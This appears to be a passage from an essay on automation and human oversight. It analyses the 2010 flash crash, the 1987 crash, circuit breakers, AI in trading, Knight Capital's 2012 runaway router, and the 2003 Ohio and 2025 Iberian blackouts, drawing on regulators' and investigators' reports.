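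They also found that, from 2:42:45, some firms that traded SPY away from the exchanges were reporting their trades late. The delay grew to 90 seconds, at which point the rules required a warning label. For three and a half minutes, old high prices appeared as if they were live among the current ones in the data traders were using. The researchers counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which reported prices for SPY differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any other day they checked. Some programs may have withdrawn because the true price was unclear, or the delays may just have been a result of the frantic trading. Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, attributes the crash to small data errors, which is more than this evidence supports.

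Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash* (2019). They argue that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the big seller dependent on the few buyers in one market. Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. This order may support their explanation, though a sudden shortage of buyers could have caused both the drift and the crash. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other causes that researchers have proposed.

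All these researchers had far better records than most accident investigators get. But while the BEA could simulate Air France 447 without the pilot's inputs, nobody can rerun 6 May without Sarao or Waddell & Reed. The records contain orders and trades but not the code or reasoning that produced them. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some program had been reading the deep part of the book and had reacted to Sarao's orders. In this sense the market was opaque even to experts with years to study it. Automation only partly explains this opacity, since the researchers could not recover the human traders' reasoning either.

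### Narrower spreads and the crash of 1987

Markets run by people were also hard to follow. *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a 2011 Foresight review for the British government by Daniel Beunza and three other academics, recounts how the SEC concluded in 1963 that it could not properly supervise a loose network of dealers who traded by telephone. The SEC favoured electronic quotes partly because they leave a record. The review argues that automation has eroded the trading floor's informal rules and human judgement, but credits it with narrower spreads, cheaper trading and better surveillance. Kirilenko's study depended on such an electronic record. Automation had made the market easier for regulators to inspect afterwards, even if traders found it harder to follow at the time.

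The best-known evidence on spreads is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Menkveld. In early 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically, one group of shares at a time. The change helped fast programs more than people, so the researchers could estimate the effect of algorithmic trading by comparing shares that had switched with shares that had not. Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading increased, mainly in large companies. This is good evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads in ordinary conditions. But prices were mostly rising during the study, so it provides little evidence about panics, when programs may withdraw.

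Investors gain from narrow spreads every day, whereas the damage on 6 May lasted less than an hour for most of them. The Dow closed about 3 per cent down. The quick recovery did not help everyone. The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so someone whose automatic order sold a share at half its earlier price had to accept the loss. Similar but smaller events have happened since, including one in the American government bond market on 15 October 2014.

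The crash of 19 October 1987 was far worse than the flash crash. The Dow fell 22.6 per cent in one day and took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. People handled most of the trading, and many dealers stopped answering their telephones. This suggests that human judgement does not reliably steady markets.

However, the market was already partly automated in 1987. Many large funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell more futures as prices fell. Computers calculated the amounts, and people usually placed the orders. The presidential task force under Nicholas Brady put much of the blame on this mechanical selling, which went ahead regardless of price. Waddell & Reed's program also sold regardless of price. A rule whose selling lowers prices and so triggers more selling can therefore cause a crash even at the speed of human trading. In 2010, fast programs shortened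 both the fall and the recovery, which left people less time to find out what was happening.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading or limits price movements when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after 1987, but these did not trigger on 6 May 2010. A narrower CME rule did pause E-mini trading that day, because a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction.

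The five-second pause was long enough for programs to place new orders but much too short for a person to diagnose the crash. If the pause did end the fall, it did so by interrupting the loop and letting buyers return, while people still did not understand what was happening. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that it ended the fall, because they found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed and began to recover only when the late reports also stopped for a while. They suggest that the pause may have helped by accident, if it gave the firms reporting late time to catch up.

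The pause also covered only one market. IHS Markit blames much of the crash on poorly coordinated circuit breakers and thinks the "limit up/limit down" rules that American exchanges adopted later give substantial protection. These rules stop a share from trading outside a band around its recent price and halt trading if the price stays at the edge of that band. They would have prevented the trades at one cent. If only some markets halt, though, people who need to sell will go to the ones still open.

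Unlike an aircraft in flight, a share market can stop for a few minutes with little harm, provided that related markets stop too. How much a halt helps depends on why prices are falling. On 6 May there was no bad news to discover, so time alone was enough to bring buyers back. In March 2020, market-wide halts stopped American share trading on four days, but prices kept falling for weeks because the spreading pandemic was real bad news.

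### AI in trading

Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed formula, so the crash is evidence about automation and only indirectly about programs that learn from data. Goehmann cites estimates that algorithms now carry out 60 to 70 per cent of trades, but that figure includes simple formulas as well as learning systems.

Official bodies have mostly issued warnings, which do not show that AI has already caused a crash. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that cause it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock. Goehmann had suggested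 tests with duplicated quotes, missing values and wrong timestamps.

*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) provides a little direct evidence from cryptocurrencies. It examines how its trading model, which relies mainly on the imbalance between buy and sell orders, performed in the crash of 10 October 2025. As selling pressure built up, the model traded on a predicted fall and made a large profit, while its predictions went far outside their usual range. At about 23:27 someone placed a single large buy order near the current price, and the model immediately predicted a sharp rise and traded on it.

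The researchers warn that if many traders used such models, a small fall could create an imbalance, set off automatic selling and deepen the imbalance. They observed only how one model behaved, not this loop. But the model's reaction to a single order makes the disputed theory about Sarao more plausible, since it shows that one trader's order can mislead a program that reads the order book. Sarao's orders were further from the current price, and nobody knows whether any program was reading that part of the book in 2010.

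## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unintended trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. One of its servers had started running a program that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's case is a cleaner test than the flash crash of whether operators can follow their own automation, because Knight owned the faulty program and employed the people who had to stop it, while nobody was in charge of the market in the flash crash.

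Most of the details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### An old program and a reused switch

Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If used after that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

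In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new code on an updated server and Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

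Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 companies' shares, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

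### What Knight's staff could see

The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when some early orders passed through the router and an internal system began sending staff automatic emails. It sent 97 before the opening, which mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would have had to remember a function abandoned in 2003, and the word "disabled" did little to suggest that it was about to start trading. The emails would have been more useful after the opening, because they named the faulty function, but nobody used them then either.

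Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position growing in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in less than a second at its average rate of growth. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

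The staff therefore knew that something was badly wrong but not what. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second- or third-hand account based partly on what insiders said, engineers first suspected new trading algorithms and switched them off, then followed the logs to the router and decided to restore its previous version. The SEC confirms that Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so flagged orders now triggered it there too.

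The repair was a reasonable guess, because new code had gone into use that morning and engineers routinely deal with a faulty update by restoring the last version that worked. This was expert intuition of the kind Kahneman and Klein describe, but the familiar pattern was misleading here, since the old version had worked only because nobody was setting the flag.

Nothing in the router was beyond human understanding. The SEC could explain the fault in a few paragraphs, and a programmer could probably have found it in an afternoon. But the router was opaque to the staff, who had 45 minutes to find the fault while it cost Knight $10 million a minute. Step 1 holds at Knight only in this limited sense, and much of the opacity came from a poor screen and a catch-all account. There is no sign of the lost skill in step 2. The staff responded badly, as step 4 predicts, but Knight had given them no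 guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Carelessness and speed

*How To Test Your Software To Avoid Technical Glitches* (2013) reports that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, blamed the failures at Knight and two exchanges on basic "technology 101" issues rather than complexity. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post on jrvarma.in, identifies three careless mistakes: leaving usable code on the servers in 2003, changing it without testing in 2005, and missing a server in 2012. It ranks the untested change as the worst. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the whole event.

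If Knight was just careless with its software, more automation might have helped. *Knightmare* (2014) uses the case to argue that firms should fully automate the installation of new code. (It also wrongly states that Knight went bankrupt. The firm survived on $400 million of rescue financing and merged with a competitor in 2013.) However, the insider account blames a script that failed to reach one server but reported success. The SEC's version, in which a technician missed a server, is better supported because the regulator had Knight's cooperation. In either version, comparing the servers afterwards would have exposed the mistake.

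Carelessness caused the fault, but the loss was so large because the router traded so fast. A clerk on an old trading floor who forgot to cross off completed orders and repeated a trade every ten seconds would make 270 unwanted trades in 45 minutes. At Knight's average loss of $115 per trade, those would cost about $31,000. Knight's router made almost 1,500 trades a second. The SEC likewise wrote that without proper controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

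Better software maintenance would have made such an error less likely, but Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, told the SEC's 2012 roundtable on market technology that software errors will always happen. A firm that trades at this speed therefore also needs controls that limit the damage. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

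Knight's mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that the SEC's order measures Knight against the rules and cannot explain why the choices of Knight's staff made sense to them at the time. It asks whether readers would think Knight so imprudent if the same mistakes had cost $1,000. This caution is especially fair for the 97 emails, because the SEC did not report how many other automatic messages the same people received, which makes it hard to judge how much these stood out. The missing limit on the router is harder to excuse this way, because the SEC had described that danger almost two years earlier.

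### The market access rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule for brokers, the firms with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of what the rule was meant to prevent. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's loss is weak support for step 3 because, although nobody had foreseen this particular chain of mistakes, the regulator had foreseen the kind of failure it led to, and a limit on orders works whatever the cause.

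The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires automatic checks before an order reaches the market. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule also ended "naked" access, in which customers traded under a broker's name without any such checks.

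Knight was already subject to the rule in 2012. It checked orders on their way into the router but did not compare them with the orders that came out. Its price cap did not apply to orders meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were in that group. When Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls, it mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

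Only a check on the router's outputs could have caught Knight's error, because the router turned good inputs into bad outputs. The jrvarma.in post argues that the SEC asked too much here, because a program that receives data only from other checked programs does not normally repeat the checks. That practice is sensible protection against bad inputs, but not against errors the program itself introduces.

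Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, it would have lost about $140,000 if the router had stopped automatically at the 33 Account's $2 million limit.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Firms still break it in similar ways. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted some types of order from price checks, or relied on outside suppliers' controls without understanding them. FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, for bonds and similar securities. For "soft" blocks, which a person can release, it wants staff to write down their reasons and a supervisor to review them. The report does not say how many firms had each failing, so readers cannot tell from it whether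 compliance is improving.

### A firm that stops when it cannot see

In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied how trading firms try to avoid such accidents. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. They interviewed 18 people there, some more than once, visited three times for a couple of days each, and read internal incident reports.

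They argue that automated markets have both of the properties Perrow considered dangerous. Interactions are complex because many firms with different strategies trade across 13 American stock exchanges and more than 40 other venues. Coupling is tight because programs monitor the same order books and react within millionths of a second. But they think Perrow and the scholars of high-reliability organisations paid too little attention to a system's surroundings. A trading firm's surroundings are largely other firms' programs, which react to whatever the firm does.

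Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 companies' shares while the price moved by over 10 per cent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. The failure spread, as predicted in step 5, but it did not cause a general fall in prices like that of May 2010.

The firms that Min and Borch studied commonly tested strategies on past data, gradually increased the amounts they traded, and had a "kill switch" that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Tyler's precautions went further, as it showed in February 2017, when a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables that linked London to its trading server near Chicago. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that one could replace the other, but the anchor caused a common-mode failure.

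Tyler's system kept trading normally, but the staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading took charge under a written procedure, tried a slower manual tool, decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch. When the connection came back about twelve hours later, the staff checked every order and reviewed how they had handled the incident. Tyler stopped trading before anything had gone wrong because its staff could not monitor the system well enough, whereas Knight kept trading while its managers watched a position that nobody could explain.

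In 2018 Tyler also hired a law firm to run a disaster exercise in which several of Tyler's strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its monitoring was faulty. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make this possible. They then answered the questions a regulator would ask, and later tightened some monitoring procedures.

Even so, Tyler needed almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch after the cables broke. At Knight's average rate of loss, half an hour would have cost about $300 million. Min and Borch expect most firms to react faster to a fault in the trading itself, but still conclude that good organisation needs automatic controls to back it up. Their study describes sensible practices in detail, but it has no figures comparing losses at careful and careless firms, so it cannot show how many accidents those practices prevent. Tyler, which let them publish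 its name, also wanted to be seen as a leader in managing risk.

When firms stop trading, they can also harm the rest of the market, as many did by withdrawing during the flash crash. Min and Borch therefore suggest stronger duties for market makers, the firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell. Under the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, market makers in derivatives need to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Experts at the SEC's roundtable supported kill switches but warned regulators against letting them be triggered too easily, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012).

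Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, think that a duty to keep quoting prices makes firms reluctant to stop trading when they suspect a fault, and that firms should be able to stop without fear of punishment. They also want traders to report errors anonymously, as airline staff do, and independent investigators to study market failures. They go too far in calling such accidents "unpreventable", since a second check of Knight's eight servers could have prevented its accident. But reports of near misses might have warned other firms about problems like the one Knight had in October 2011.

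The two proposals suit different situations. A firm with a faulty program should stop trading at once, while a firm whose programs are working helps the market by continuing to trade when prices fall. But in the first minutes, a firm may not know whether its programs are faulty. Knight's engineers spent the start of that morning looking for the fault in the wrong programs.

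## Two blackouts: North America in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

Grid operators who distrust their software can't simply shut the grid down, as a trading firm can stop trading, because customers would lose power. In Ohio in August 2003, an alarm program failed without warning, and operators did not know that they were losing power lines. In Spain in April 2025, operators had to manually switch the devices that could have lowered a dangerously high voltage, and the grid collapsed before they had time. Each blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The Ohio failure is a standard example of people relying on automation that fails, while the Spanish blackout happened partly because there was too little automation.

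### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations must produce it as customers use it. The current alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more than the stations produce, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. A large fall can damage turbines, so automatic devices respond by disconnecting blocks of customers, a step engineers call load shedding.

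Keeping voltage steady requires a separate balance of reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either. A long power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current and supplies it when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Operators can then lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Very low voltage can make a grid collapse, and very high voltage can cause arcs, so protective devices disconnect equipment when the voltage goes too far either way.

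Grid operators cannot choose which lines electricity flows through. If a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, stretch and sag. Grids therefore usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires that they be able to lose any one line or generator without further failures. After such a loss, North American operators had 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could withstand the next one. Operators work from computer screens in a control room and cannot watch thousands of measurements at once, so a program sounds an alarm when a switch opens or a measurement passes its limit.

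### Ohio's silent alarms

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators that the program had failed. Bainbridge had described this gap twenty years earlier. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate measurements, which operators could have checked screen by screen. But they had no reason to, because the absence of alarms normally meant that nothing was wrong.

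FirstEnergy's computer staff had some of the information the operators lacked. Unprocessed data piled up behind the stalled alarm program, and the server running it failed at 2:41. The program transferred, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed at 2:54. Each failure triggered an automatic message to the computer staff, and by 3:08 they had restarted the main server. Their tests indicated every program was running, but the alarm program was still stalled. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and no operator told them about the missing alarms until 3:42.

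Meanwhile FirstEnergy's main lines were failing one by one, because the company had let trees grow too tall beneath them.

| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 3:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 3:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
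| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | A protective device responded to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed the trouble before its operators did. The Star–South Canton line had touched a tree at 2:27, disconnected and automatically reconnected. Five minutes later American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility at the other end of the line, rang to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm, so they replied that they had seen nothing. AEP rang again at 3:19 and got the same answer, and its staff then decided their own correct reading was a "fluke". An operator at the Perry nuclear plant rang three times between about 3:35 and 3:46 to report voltage spikes, and warned that the plant might soon disconnect. One FirstEnergy operator concluded that the trouble must be in the local network or "somebody else's problem".

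Some of the calls were confusing, which makes the operators' mistake easier to understand. A crew cutting trees reported that a line had hit one, but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that power was still flowing through it. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch over several utilities, was also little help. Its own program for estimating the state of the grid was down for most of that hour, and its staff learned of the 3:05 failure only when they read the logs that evening.

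### From one overloaded line to eight states

As the main lines failed, their power moved to smaller lines, which also sagged and failed. The Sammis–Star line then carried so much current that a protective relay disconnected it. This type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply. A severe overload has a similar effect. For example, if the voltage falls by 10 per cent and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 45 per cent of its normal value (0.9 ÷ 2). The relay on Sammis–Star worked as designed, but there was no short circuit.

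The same kind of relay then disconnected many of the lines that took on the extra power. The task force found that these relays spread the blackout further and faster, and left operators less time to recognise it. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout covered parts of eight states and Ontario, with 61,800 megawatts of demand, and lasted four days in some parts of the United States. Automation also helped to contain it. In most of New England and the Canadian Maritime Provinces, automatic load shedding quickly reduced demand to match the remaining supply, and the power stayed on.

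The task force calculated that an operator could have averted the cascade and the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57. That is about 2.4 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power.

The silent alarms only partly explain why nobody did this. Because of them, the operators lost the 37 minutes between the first line failure and 3:42, when one operator told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick". About 24 minutes then remained, but FirstEnergy neither declared an emergency nor disconnected any customers. It could disconnect few customers remotely, and its emergency plans mainly covered electricity shortages rather than overloaded lines. Its operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. With working alarms they would have had an hour, but they might still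 not have acted.

The blackout supports steps 1, 4 and 5 of the general argument. The operators could no longer see the state of the grid after a machine failed, they recognised the trouble late, and the failure spread. The blackout does not support step 2, because the operators had never dealt with a major disturbance and so had no skill in handling one for automation to erode. FirstEnergy also lacked devices, used by other utilities, that automatically disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low. The task force's modelling suggests that such devices in northeast Ohio might have shed enough load to reduce or prevent the overloads that spread the cascade.

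### A fault with a window of milliseconds

GE Energy, which made the alarm software, needed about eight weeks to find the fault. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order (*Tracking the Blackout bug*, The Register, 2004). For example, if two people open the same list, each add a line and each save it, the later save can erase the earlier line. In FirstEnergy's alarm program, two processes wrote to the same data at the same time, which corrupted it and sent the program into an endless loop.

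The two processes had to collide within milliseconds, so the fault was extremely hard to reproduce. Engineers went through about a million lines of code, then slowed the program down while feeding it alarms. GE Energy's manager said that customers had together run the software for more than three million hours, or over 340 years, without triggering the fault. He doubted that more testing would have found it. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, agreed that testing cannot find every fault in code this complex. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought that better methods for designing reliable software existed but that manufacturers were not using them.

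Both views of the software are reasonable, but FirstEnergy did not need perfect software. Its staff told the task force that the alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, so the loss of alarms was familiar even if this particular fault was almost impossible to foresee. A second program could have checked every minute that the first was still responding and sounded a warning if it was not. Such a check works whatever the cause of the failure, much like the limit on orders that would have saved Knight Capital. The case is therefore weaker evidence for step 3 than the eight-week search suggests.

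### Spain's rising voltage

After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel, which reported its findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The trouble began half an hour before the collapse with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid.

In the first disturbance, from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m., power swung about once every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced it to unstable converters in one area of southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report. Converters are the electronics that connect solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid, so this disturbance came from automatic equipment. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, power swung about once every five seconds as distant parts of the European grid sped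 up and slowed down against each other. Engineers already knew the continental grid tended to do this.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports and reconnected lines inside the country, and the oscillations died down. The lines now carried less power and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose, but it stayed within the permitted range.

The oscillations had also caused brief dips in voltage, and Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. Reconnecting reactors helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58 per cent of the reactors' total capacity was in use. Operators had to decide on each further connection and carry it out by hand.

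At 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb at many points on the grid while large renewable plants were reducing their output by a total of about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. For example, a solar plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it cut its output in half, it would absorb only 10 units, and the other 10 would remain in the grid and push the voltage up. A plant that responded to voltage would have absorbed more than 20 units as the voltage rose, if its equipment had the capacity.

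The major disconnections started 57 seconds later. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. At 12:33:16 two substations near Badajoz lost another 727 megawatts, and over the next two seconds wind and solar plants in several provinces lost 928. Each of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused the next. At 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21. The last link, a direct-current line, disconnected at 12:33:24, completing the collapse 27 seconds after the loss of the transformer.

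Grid operators' official scale for classifying incidents did not register the excess voltage in Spain, because the voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds and the scale counts a violation only after 30. The part of the panel's report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) gives these figures and adds that the earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

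### Why disconnecting customers did not help

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, a sign of too little generation. In Spain, the frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected many generators, so load shedding started late and did not correct the high voltage.

Disconnecting customers in Iberia may even have raised the voltage further. When a district loses power, the lines that supplied it carry less current, and its motors and other equipment stop absorbing reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage. In Ohio the voltage was too low and the lines were overloaded, so disconnecting customers would have helped with both.

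Rooftop solar panels caused a further difficulty, because load shedding disconnects them along with the customers. If a district uses 10 megawatts and its panels produce 6, disconnecting it reduces the load on the grid by only 4. If its panels produce 12, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. Power Magazine reports that existing load-shedding schemes often remove useful solar generation.

Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with more inertia in the panel's simulations, because the generators disconnected so quickly. Inertia comes from the heavy spinning generators in conventional power stations, which keep turning for a while when supply drops and so slow the fall in frequency. Most solar and wind plants do not naturally provide it, and some critics of renewable energy have argued that the grid lacked inertia.

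### Fast disconnection and slow correction

Spain had plenty of automation, but most of the automation that mattered that day could only disconnect equipment. Protective devices at power plants acted within seconds or less, while operators had to connect the reactors that could have lowered the voltage. Even an operator who understood the danger at 12:32:00 had less than a minute to choose the reactors and connect them. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between their first line failure and the point when the blackout could no longer be prevented.

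In Spain the manual task was the bottleneck. The case therefore counts against a simple reading of the general argument, in which people do better if machines leave them more of the work. It is consistent with Bainbridge's view that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response.

How much difference automatic reactors would have made is less certain. The panel's simulations found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the unused 42 per cent of the reactors' capacity was one possible source. But several other weaknesses contributed:

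- Spain allowed its main grid, which has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts, to reach 435 at times, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The margin was therefore 5 kilovolts at most, compared with 15 or 20 under the European limit.
- Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass.
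- Several large conventional generators gave the required reactive support less than 75 per cent of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

ENTSO-E concludes that many interacting factors caused the blackout. The blackout comes closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident than the 737 MAX crashes do, because no single failure was enough to cause it and the remedy for the oscillations contributed to another problem. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, similarly argued that a series of circumstances had gone far beyond the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of one piece of equipment. That may be true, but a grid can satisfy the rule while its voltage margin shrinks.

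It is harder to accept that nobody could have foreseen the danger. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that rising voltage and cascading disconnections of generators had never been part of a blackout on the continental European grid. But a technical note by EPRI, the research institute where Kropp worked, says that voltage in Spain had been persistently high, repeatedly exceeding the limits and often disconnecting generators and customers. The panel itself found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. The collapse was new in its speed and scale but came from an existing weakness, so Spain offers only limited support for step 3.

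Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report for Euronews that the blackout also raised political doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government and some experts rejected the criticism. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The evidence mostly supports him. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage because the rules did not require them to, and conventional generators performed poorly too. But converters did cause the first oscillation, and having many small solar installations makes a grid harder for its operators to observe.

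### What operators could not observe

In the minute before the first major disconnection, about 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants either cut their output quickly or disconnected, and investigators still do not know why. Local networks' demand on the main grid also rose by roughly 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems were switching themselves off. Neither the national grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of these systems, so investigators had to infer what happened from the records of two solar inverter manufacturers.

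Operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were providing, according to pv magazine. That gap bore directly on the danger, and as with the water level at Three Mile Island, better intuition could only partly have made up for the missing measurement.

In Ohio, accurate data existed, but the operators did not know they needed to look at it. A working alarm would have been enough to direct their attention. In Spain, even a perfect alarm program could not have reported the state of rooftop panels that nobody measured, or the faulty protection settings inside private power plants. Patient investigation of ordinary disconnections could have revealed some of those settings in advance.

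Even the investigators of the Iberian blackout had trouble working out what had happened. Modern Power Systems reports that when the panel published its first findings in October 2025, several Spanish generating companies and local network operators had not supplied all the information it needed. Digital Substation adds that the grid had too few high-resolution monitors to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had recordings of the Ohio operators' telephone calls and a detailed record of the line failures.

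### More automation and more practice

The recommendations after both blackouts call for more automation and more human understanding. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations and considered a law making reliability standards compulsory the most important. Others called for better training, clearer communication in emergencies, better real-time tools for operators and wider use of automatic protection. One would protect operators from legal liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. Even when a working alarm shows that the grid is in danger, an operator may still be unwilling to black out part of a city.

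Power Magazine lists 23 recommendations from the Iberian panel. By a rough count, seven would change what equipment does automatically, including automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and rooftop panels that stay connected through short periods of high voltage. Eleven would help people observe the grid, learn from incidents or practise for emergencies, and the remaining five mostly concern limits, settings and spare capacity. Under these proposals, machines would handle the first seconds of a disturbance, and people would have better information beforehand about how much margin was left.

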